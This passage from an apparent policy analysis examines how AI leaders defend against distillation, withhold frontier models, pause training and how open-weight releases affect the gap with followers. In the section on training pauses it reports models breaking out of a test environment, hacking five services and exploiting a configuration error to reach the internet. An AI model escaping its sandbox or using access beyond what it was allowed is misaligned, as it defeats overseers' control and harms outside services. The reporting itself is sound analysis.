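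A 90% cut to the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Interconnects estimated for Moonshot and MiniMax would leave 15 to 40 billion, several times what it takes to distil R1. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 to 4 billion, which is at most about enough to do so. The comparison is rough because Interconnects' estimate covers all kinds of text and Anthropic's covers only reasoning.

These defences also cause problems for honest customers. Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive, so customers whose requests are wrongly flagged may have to pay too. Some customers also had to adapt their software to the new limits on traces.

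O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. When an AI agent works alone for a long time, its reasoning often shows the first sign of a problem, and a user who can't read it may notice only after the agent has done damage. This is a stronger objection to summarising the reasoning than to the recent changes, which mainly closed leaks of traces that customers were not supposed to see in full. Summaries can also keep a model from revealing passwords it has memorised.

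### Learning from what customers see

OpenAI's extraction test does not measure learning from visible answers. A follower could collect a million final answers and summaries and train a student model on them without making a request that the test would count as an attack.

Javaheri and colleagues tested how much such a follower would lose. They first used an open teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so they could compare its real traces with substitutes. One model summarised each trace, and a weak model then expanded the summary into a plausible chain of reasoning, which had to be useful for training but didn't have to match the original. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the expanded summaries did worse at first than one trained on the real traces. After reinforcement learning, the two models scored essentially the same on the two harder sets of maths problems, and both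 did better than a student that had skipped distillation.

The researchers repeated this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, and again the two kinds of training data gave similar results after reinforcement learning. They also tried Gemini Flash 3.6 but had no full traces to compare, because Google had already fixed the weakness that had let them obtain these.

In reported measurements, distillation raised pass@k (the chance that a model gets a question right at least once in k attempts) more than reinforcement learning did when k was large. This supports the idea that distillation gives reinforcement learning some successes to build on. Rough examples may be good enough to provide those successes.

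All the student models had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and all the tasks were maths. Kimi K3 has nearly a thousand times as many parameters, and coding agents work on much longer tasks. Javaheri and colleagues expect the result to apply to agents, which produce many visible intermediate outputs, but did not test this. OpenAI's own comparison of summaries with exact traces is consistent with the result, except at the highest computing power tested.

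A leader could remove more information from its answers, but honest customers need that information too. Someone who asks for a mathematical proof wants every step, whether they are a researcher or a distiller. Javaheri and colleagues argue that customers would choose a better model with weaker defences over a well-protected one that is harder to use. They make an exception for particular subjects. Claude Fable 5 refuses some cybersecurity requests, which reportedly stopped a rival from using it to improve its own model's hacking skills. But refusing means giving up sales in that subject, so this example doesn't show that a leader can both sell an ability and protect it.

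### Making answers worse to learn from

Another defence leaves the reasoning visible but alters it so that a student model learns less from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). The defender doesn't know which student model a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy.

For each possible next token, the defender would like to know how much worse the proxy would become at some task, such as maths, after training on that token. Working this out directly would take a separate training step and a long test for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They make a second copy of the proxy and shift its weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at maths. If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does,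 training on that token pushes a student towards the damaged version. The harm from token v is approximately

D(v) = [log p_damaged(v) − log p_proxy(v)] / ε

where ε is the size of the shift. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_T(v)/τ + λD(v))

where p_T(v) is again the teacher's normal probability for the token and τ is the temperature, which controls how random its choices are. The defender chooses λ, and a higher value gives more protection and worse answers. Suppose the teacher gives one token 50% and another 40%, with τ set to 1. If λD is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the second token's weight rises from 0.40 to 0.66, and the teacher will now choose it more often than the first.

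The teacher was a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the proxy was a smaller Qwen model and the student was a Llama model. At one setting, the teacher still got 70% of the answers right, yet training on its traces left the student worse at the task than before. Getting the same protection by raising the temperature alone cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. The defence worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families, which matters because a real defender would have to guess which model the student is.

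The protection from antidistillation sampling doesn't seem to last through further training. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Each one made the student worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions were almost as good as one trained on unaltered traces, and better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The strongest version still had an effect, but only because the teacher had become very bad. The researchers think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. The models were tiny, with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and a student a third of that size, so the results are better evidence that tests done immediately after distillation can mislead than of how well the defence would work for Claude.

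Researchers have tried to improve on the original method in several ways during 2026:

- *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes rewriting the teacher's traces. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, this cut students' accuracy to about 10%, close to random guessing. Swapping just 30 tokens in a trace had a limited effect.
- *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) is an attempt to keep the reasoning fluent. It also addresses a running cost of antidistillation sampling, which has to consult the proxy for every token it generates.
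- *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats the problem as a game between a defender and a distiller who looks for signs of tampering. The defender changes only the few parts of a trace that matter most to a student, so that the rest stays coherent.

A student model that performs at chance level may improve once its developer trains it further. Javaheri and colleagues found that earlier tests left out this step. Most of these methods also assume that the service shows full reasoning traces, which the leading companies don't do.

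Distillers may also notice the changes. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, Chinese developers already use quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A distiller that normally discards wrong answers would also discard many altered ones, even without knowing they were altered.

The agencies nevertheless recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. This spares most customers, but anyone the company suspects by mistake gets worse answers without knowing why. A researcher may publish a subtly wrong answer, whereas if the request had been blocked, they could have complained or used another model.

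Anthropic already uses hidden interventions to make Claude Fable 5 less useful for developing competing models, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). For example, it can alter the prompt or steer the model's internal activity. Its measures against distillation in the same model, however, are visible to the user. Anthropic expected the hidden interventions to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Even so little traffic could include a large share of the independent researchers who study how models are built, because they do much of the same work as competitors.

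### Finding the accounts

A single request is rarely enough to identify a distiller. Anthropic cites a prompt asking for data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business might send but which becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic also looks for shared payment methods and for accounts active at the same times. The American agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions that produce as much traffic as a large company would.

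Distillers can avoid some of these signs by spreading their requests across many accounts. Moonshot's alleged ten-day operation against Claude averaged fewer than six requests per account per day, and the July campaign against OpenAI averaged about four requests per user. Any per-account limit low enough to stop either campaign would also stop ordinary customers, so a company has to find the connections between accounts.

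Combining evidence from many accounts also reduces mistakes. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt, and a classifier catches all of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of other requests. In a million requests, it would flag 100 extraction attempts and about 1,000 innocent requests. Banning every flagged customer would therefore mostly punish innocent people. Several flagged accounts that share payment details are much better evidence of extraction.

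Javaheri and colleagues thought in September that companies could probably detect coordinated campaigns only after the fact. A month later, Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of a campaign starting. OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, and the pace increased considerably over the summer. These numbers show that the companies are working harder, but a rise in bans could mean better detection or more distillers, and the counts exclude accounts that nobody found.

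Identity checks make each replacement account harder to get. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. The stricter checks fall mainly on the students, researchers and small companies that those programmes exist to help. A reseller with real documents could also pass the checks and then sell access.

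Distillation is hardest to detect when the requests are genuine, such as the customer questions that Moonshot allegedly passed to Claude. Anthropic linked one of them to the Chinese military, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Real people wrote these questions, so they would not have the repetitive structure of prompts written to extract training data. The company passing them on could save each answer and train on it later.

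Followers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a leader's model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this route elusive, while direct attacks may be simple enough to stop. The buyer never contacts the leader, so there is no account to ban. But the buyer is limited to the questions the original users asked, and can't focus on a chosen skill or follow up on a hard problem. If buying records is the main route left, leaders will have made distillation less useful without ending it.

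### One weak provider is enough

A distiller that loses access to Claude can turn to another leader's model. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Information's unnamed sources said that the two companies had turned to OpenAI because of Anthropic's restrictions, and that OpenAI had looser defences. Nobody has published server logs or training data that would confirm this. The claim is plausible because, in OpenAI's test, more than half of the attacks on GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning succeeded under the original safeguards.

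If the report is right, Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer lost most of its access to one leader but kept its access to another, so the model's lag of 93 days does not show what happens when followers lose access to leaders' reasoning. Models trained after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November would be a better test, but only if the companies behind Gemini and Grok, which the American agencies also list as targets, have closed the same gaps. Even then, followers could use open-weight models as teachers.

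Leaders have a reason to cooperate, because each company sees only its own traffic and the agencies say that distillers switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. If Anthropic finds a network of accounts and shares its technical details, OpenAI can look for the same network before those accounts do much harm. Both companies say they share such information, and OpenAI sent its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels.

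Cloud companies that host leaders' models also have to take part in defending against distillation. After the July campaign, OpenAI still had to extend the protections on its own services to the versions of its models that partners host.

AI companies have mixed incentives to block distillation. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. A rival with weaker checks could earn some of that money, although it would also be giving away its own technology. The Frontier Model Forum wants the industry to agree on shared norms, but acknowledges that this is difficult because distillation has both legitimate and harmful uses.

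### Contracts, sanctions and talks

AI leaders have little legal protection against distillation. Because distillation is legal, their main claim is that a customer has broken a contract. OpenAI can close the account of a customer who breaks its rule against training competing models on its outputs. Recovering damages from a foreign developer that used false names and a reseller would be much harder.

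The American agencies' advisory doesn't change this, because it only makes recommendations. These include altering responses, improving detection, and comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the services that combine access to several models.

The government has threatened to go further. On 23 July 2026, the day after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to intellectual property theft. Sanctions can cut a company off from American banks and customers. Exporters need a licence to supply certain American technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List.

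These penalties would make the consequences of getting caught worse without making distillers easier to catch. They might hurt some developers less than expected, since export controls already keep the best American chips from them. A company that earns money abroad or depends on American software would have more to lose.

Bessent's threat also depends on the line between ordinary use and theft, which the two governments have not agreed on. At the talks in Chengdu that month, American officials said only that some activities could amount to theft. The Straits Times reported that when Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation on 17 November, the department referred to earlier statements by officials, including Bessent. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI models.

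RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse, and that broader policies might be needed. This is plausible for followers who are short of chips, because distillation could become much more expensive and still cost them less than running their own experiments.

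The companies asking for tighter controls would benefit commercially from them. Contracts that forbid training on a leader's outputs apply to American start-ups and universities as well as Chinese developers, and a broad law against distillation could protect the leaders from all of them. The revenue Anthropic says it has given up suggests that it takes the threat seriously, but a company might also accept that loss to keep competitors away. Rules against fraudulent accounts and unauthorised resale would address the conduct Anthropic and OpenAI have described without preventing honest customers from training models on answers they have paid for.

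## Frontier models kept from the public, and pauses in training

A follower cannot distil a model that it cannot query, so the surest defence against distillation is not to sell the model. Premise 3 is that leaders can withhold their best models without losing the race. In 2026, leaders held back several models, mostly for no more than a few months. They also paused some of their training, which can shorten their lead.

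### How a release delay adds to the lag

If a follower must learn from a leader's released model to match it, its total lag is the time the leader waits before release plus the time the follower then takes to catch up. If catching up takes four months, Epoch AI's average for early 2026, a two-month release delay leaves the follower six months behind the internal frontier, the best model inside the leading company. A six-month delay leaves it ten months behind. A comparison of public models would show a four-month lag in both cases.

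This formula assumes that the follower makes no progress towards the new level until the release, but followers also do their own research and pick up ideas that leak early. If, without the release, a follower would reach that level b months after the leader, its lag is the smaller of d + c and b. The table shows the lag when b is eight months.

| Release delay | Lag behind internal frontier, follower needs the release | Lag behind internal frontier, follower could manage alone in 8 months | Lag that outsiders measure in the second case |
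|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 10 months | 8 months | 2 months |

In this example, a leader gains nothing by holding a model back for more than four months, because the follower would reach the same level independently. A long delay can also make the follower appear to be catching up. With the six-month delay, the follower matches the model only two months after its release, but it is further behind the internal frontier than with a two-month delay.

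If scaling01 is right, Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos between late December 2026 and early March 2027. That would be six and a half to nine months after the release of Fable 5, a public model of about the same ability. Measured from when Cloutier and colleagues estimate Mythos finished training, the lag behind the internal frontier would be ten to twelve and a half months.

### What leaders held back in 2026

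Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026, which gave defenders time to prepare for its hacking abilities. Other customers waited about two months for Fable 5.

In June, Anthropic suspended access to Fable and Mythos to comply with a Commerce Department directive, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. The Atlantic Council describes the episode as a short experiment in using export controls, previously applied to chips, to keep adversaries away from a model. Fable had come out on 9 June, so its suspension lasted about three weeks at most. That could have delayed a rival's data collection by as long, but it also interrupted Anthropic's own service.

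Since then, the government has again left companies to decide which customers are a security risk, and they have made different choices. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military, but export rules on AI do not cover their subsidiaries. Google says it permits services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation. OpenAI says it accepts some Chinese-owned companies where it can enforce its protections, and in June it suspended developers affiliated with Alibaba on suspicion of distillation. A country-by-country ban does not establish who owns a customer, so a leader that wants to sell a model to other companies but keep it from followers has to find out who the owners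 are.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra for a much shorter time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, selected organisations got the model first, in September 2026, and all paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions for longer because it had found that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) reports that by early December OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Cyber, a line of specialised models, through Amazon's cloud. While the cyber functions were restricted, followers could still learn from Astra's coding, mathematics and office work.

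OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September over safety concerns. About seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which gave customers and distillers a newer model to use. Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at launch.

OpenAI has published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced with a model it has not released, which is the clearest case of a frontier model kept from the public. Followers can read the manuscripts and train on them, but they cannot use the model to generate more. Fine-tuning datasets typically hold about a million prompts, so 722 papers are a small substitute for access, though they show followers that such results are possible. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a similar demonstration by Anthropic, in which one of its mathematicians used an unreleased research version of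 Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

Most of these delays are too short to test premise 3 properly. They show that a leader can hold a model back for two months and stay a leader. A leader would take a much larger risk by keeping its best general-purpose model to itself for six months or a year while rivals sold theirs.

### Pauses in training

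A leader can continue its research while withholding a finished model, but it loses time if it pauses training. If it loses p months of progress and followers lose none, its lead shrinks by p months.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, though smaller runs and evaluations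 continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The second pause, which lasted 11 days, began in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them break out and reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported three weeks later. METR and Redwood Research separately found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

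The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of a four-month lead. OpenAI probably lost less time than that, because it did other work during the August pause and its researchers could plan experiments for later. But the 25 days don't include the delay to the largest run or the work that OpenAI had to move to more secure systems.

The new monitoring may cost OpenAI about as much time as the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. If this applied to all its research, each experiment would need 1.2 times as much compute. At the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute used earlier, making up for that would take

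ln 1.2 / ln 15 ≈ 0.067 years, or about 25 days.

This is an upper estimate, since the figure covers only the running of monitored models, not pre-training. The delay is also one-off, so as long as the overhead stays at 20%, OpenAI falls 25 days behind where it would have been and then improves at the same rate as before.

How much followers gain from this lost time depends on how they have been catching up. A follower that makes its own discoveries gains the full 25 days, but one that mostly distils or copies is delayed too, because it has to wait longer for something new to learn from. While OpenAI was not training, Anthropic and Google could continue, and Chinese developers could learn from whatever those two companies released. A company that pauses alone can therefore lose its place among the leaders without followers getting much closer to the best model available.

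An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had also delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security, and that it might slow down or hold back even when this costs it money.

Both companies now want developers to slow down together. Dario Amodei argued for this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a more specific proposal on the company's behalf. Developers would agree on a measurable limit to their models' capabilities and stay below it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to the current method of reading a model's reasoning for signs of trouble.

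A limit of this kind would affect the lead more than OpenAI's pauses did. If the American leaders all stopped at the limit, a follower that was four months behind and progressing independently would catch up in four months. A follower that depended on the leaders' outputs and ideas would slow down as it approached the limit, because it would have nothing further to copy. The leaders could use the time to make their models safer, but they would lose their lead in capability unless followers accepted the limit too. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether developers of open-weight models would accept it.

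In August, Pachocki said OpenAI's safety work was urgent partly because of "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This competition is a reason to finish the safety work before others reach the same level, but it is also the usual reason for not pausing training.

### The pressure to release

A leader that keeps its best model for internal use gives up revenue and the chance to learn from users' work, and a rival that releases its own model can gain both. Investors also look at revenue and user numbers, which a secret model cannot increase. The leader could earn money from weaker models instead, but only while they are better or cheaper than what its rivals sell.

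Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. She reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some want to keep future frontier models internal, and others want to stop training new ones. Researchers and other employees told her they feared that executives would put profits before safety. Her sources are anonymous and on one side of the argument, but the companies' own pauses confirm that the safety problems are real.

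Some people Mills spoke to favour a compromise in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and customers buy products built on them, for example in science or mathematics. This would preserve some revenue and make distillation harder, because a customer who buys a finished chemical design learns less about the model than one who can send it a million questions of their own choosing. The compromise would suit coding less well, since a programmer who uses an AI agent all day needs to give it instructions and see what it does. Coding is also one of the abilities that followers allegedly most want to copy.

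A leader that holds a model back for safety reasons may also get less value from it, because it can use the model to speed up its research only if it considers the model safe enough to run. Mills's sources say the strongest models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. In September, OpenAI suspended both training and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

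### What outsiders can know about the internal frontier

Mills's sources say the unreleased models at both companies are far more powerful than the public ones, but they do not quantify the difference. Pachocki's post provides the most precise public evidence because it includes OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. Developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets, and Pachocki concedes that publishing them helps competitors judge OpenAI's position.

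The measure is called log-perplexity. OpenAI takes text that it kept out of training, in this case a fixed sample of the company's own code, and checks what probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the score is

−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

A lower score is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the scores correspond to the following typical probabilities (geometric means) for the correct token.

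| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving long-standing mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Small changes in the score can accompany large changes in ability. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that after OpenAI upgraded the model at 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematics questions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

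Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph also shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. This is good evidence that in late November OpenAI had a better pre-trained model than any it was selling. It is much weaker evidence of how much better the finished model would be, because the measure leaves out post-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score similarly on the graph, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Mowshowitz also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

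The scores cannot yet show which company is ahead. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' score per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 760 on the same document. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first scores 0.76 and the second about 0.58. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, but both companies would have to test on the same text. No other developer has published comparable figures. METR's report on Anthropic may contain some, but the public has only a redacted version.

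Public benchmarks understate how far leaders' best models are ahead of followers' public ones, probably by a modest amount in ordinary times. If leaders release their models two to four months after finishing them and gain about 15 ECI points a year, their internal models should score 2.5 to 5 points higher than their public ones. Followers' unreleased models would offset some of that difference. The difference could be larger in late 2026, because OpenAI's pre-training has improved unusually fast this year and Mills's sources describe a gap that sounds larger than a few points.

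## Fewer and later open-weight releases

Premise 4 of the argument for a wider gap is that strong open-weight models will become scarcer and that followers need them.

If a strong follower stops publishing weights, the measured gap between open and closed models widens at once, even though no developer has become worse at building AI. In Raschka's December figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If Moonshot had withheld K3.1 Pro's weights and Ergo had been the next best open-weight model, the open-weight lag would have been 84 days longer. Moonshot's own distance from Anthropic would not have changed. But firms that had planned to build on K3.1 Pro would have fallen behind, because they would have had to keep using an older model.

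Comparing the leaders' best models with the followers' best, open or closed, shows whether the strongest followers have slowed down, but not what has happened to the smaller firms that depend on those followers.

### What each group of followers would lose

A firm that adapts published weights trails the frontier by the sum of three delays: the lag of the developer that trained the base model, the wait between that model's launch and the publication of its weights, and the time the firm needs to adapt it. If the developer is four months behind, publishes the weights after 12 days, and the adaptation takes two months, the firm's product comes out almost six and a half months behind the frontier. If the developer never publishes the weights, the firm has to stay with its old base model. With the leaders gaining about 15 ECI points a year, the firm then falls about 1.25 points further behind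 each month until it finds a better base.

Some of these builders are national projects. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six that used models from France's Mistral, including Denmark's Danish Foundation Models, Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM. Lambert thinks most countries can probably start such a project only with open models. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open-weight models uncritically, it will only exchange one dependency for another.

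Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai train their own base models, so they would mainly lose access to each other's work. Lambert describes Chinese developers deliberately building on their peers' innovations, whereas American researchers learn rivals' secrets by chatting with friends after work. The loss would be smaller if companies that withheld their weights still published papers about their methods.

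A company that stopped publishing its weights would also lose free outside research on its models. When Llama was the leading open model, researchers in both countries ran their experiments on it, and Lambert says their findings influenced later models. Qwen now has that position, so Alibaba gets a lot of this research.

Followers would also have fewer teacher models that they could legally distil using full output probabilities. Some licences explicitly allow distillation. For example, Meta lets developers distil its newest open-weight model into smaller ones, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. If leaders manage to protect their outputs from distillation, followers will need open-weight teachers more, so a shortage of them would make that protection more effective.

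Published weights also limit what the leaders can charge. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, says that hosting companies generally run open-weight models for less than a tenth of the leaders' price per token. He compares these models to generic medicines and says that a huge number of customers would switch to them if the leaders raised their prices fivefold overnight. Without that alternative, leaders could charge more and spend the money on chips, which would also widen the gap. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be.

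### Who has published and who has stopped

Meta, which used to publish its Llama models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model. Consensus Drift quotes an assessment, apparently Meta's own, that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing" because of its risks. In August, Meta published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). On 15 October, it published an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta describes additional safety training for the open version and says it released the model because everyone should have access to the best models.

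Meta has not released the weights of its best model. Muse Spark Open derives from Muse Spark 1.2, and the stronger Muse Wonder models are available only through Meta's services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). OpenAI made a similar choice in 2025 when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model much less capable than GPT-5.

Alibaba, by contrast, increasingly releases new models first through its own service, and some only there, Alderson reports. He gives no explanation from Alibaba. The obvious commercial reason is that a company with a large cloud business earns more when customers can't run the model elsewhere.

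Moonshot and Mistral still publish their flagship models, after a short period in which only they can sell them. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Mistral began a preview of its trillion-parameter Large 4 on 6 October and promised the weights for 27 October, according to *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026). It published them on 29 October, the date of Hugging Face's announcement, *Welcome Le Chonk* (merve, 2026). The published version was better than the preview because Mistral had spent the three weeks in between on more reinforcement learning.

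DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi have also continued to release open-weight models. The American start-up Reflection AI joined them in early October with Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

The table lists the open-weight models that led the field at some point, along with other important releases.

| Model (developer) | Standing at release | First access | Weights published | Wait |
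|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | Strongest open-weight model | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | None |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Nine ECI points below GPT-5 | August 2025 | August 2025 | None |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Strongest open-weight model | 16 July 2026 | By September 2026 | Under 11 weeks |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | Weak on hard coding tasks | Early October 2026 | Early October 2026 | None |
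| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Strongest American one, according to Meta | April 2026 (first Muse Spark) | 15 October 2026 | About six months, less from version 1.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | Level with the best for coding | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 23 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Strongest open-weight model | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 days |

Moonshot's place in this table leaves everyone who builds on open weights vulnerable to a policy change at one company. By Epoch AI's scores, Moonshot also made the open-weight models that overtook o3 in January 2026 and GPT-5 in April, so if it stopped releasing weights, developers would lose access to many of the strongest new open models.

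Open-weight models from outside China vary widely in performance. In a chart published by Mistral for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Mistral's Large 4 scores 41%, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 40%, Muse Spark Open 6% and Beam 3%. Metro Libre reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% in Moonshot's own tests. A start-up that lost access to new Chinese weights could still get a model as good as GLM-5.3 on this test, but only from Mistral. Mistral chose which results to display and did not include K3.1 Pro. When Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, K3.1 Pro was already on sale and its weights were six days from release.

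### Licences and missing skills

Published weights increasingly come with conditions for large companies. Under Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro, a company needs a separate agreement if it offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Alderson mentions the naming rule in the April licence for Kimi K2.6, but no restriction on hosting.

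Meta also sets a revenue limit of $20 million. Financial Express reports that a business must sign a commercial licence before selling access to Muse Spark Open if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above that amount over the previous 12 months. DeepSeek's permissive licences have no such limit, and Alderson says its terms have become looser over time.

These conditions apply to companies that rent the model out or put it in a very popular product. A follower can still study the weights, train them further or distill them into another model, so the conditions should affect prices more than the gap in capability. Even the effect on prices may be small, because seven outside services, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta published it.

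Moonshot also weakened the model it published, K3.1 Pro, by removing cybersecurity data from its training to limit malicious use. The released version solves 81% of the problems on a hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Mistral instead trained Large 4 to refuse malicious cyber requests, and reports that it refuses 96.6% of them. CFG points out that anyone with the weights can undo refusal training with minimal effort. Restoring the skills K3.1 Pro lacks is harder because a user has to teach them to the model, but it still has most of the unrestricted version's hacking ability.

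If other developers follow Moonshot, measurements of the open-weight lag in hacking will become harder to interpret. A model could score lower because its developer is behind, or because the developer left something out on purpose.

### Why developers publish, and why they stop

When a follower publishes its model's weights, other companies can compete with it to sell access to that model. These hosting companies only have to pay for computers and electricity, while the developer also has to recover the cost of training. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Customers benefit, but the developer has less to spend on its next model.

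Releasing open weights brings a developer users who would not otherwise have tried its models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says Chinese companies gained trust, brand recognition and worldwide adoption by doing so, but gave up revenue. A company that was little known two years ago has more to gain from this than OpenAI does. Mistral appeals to European governments and companies that want a model they can run and control themselves, and a closed service would undermine that offer.

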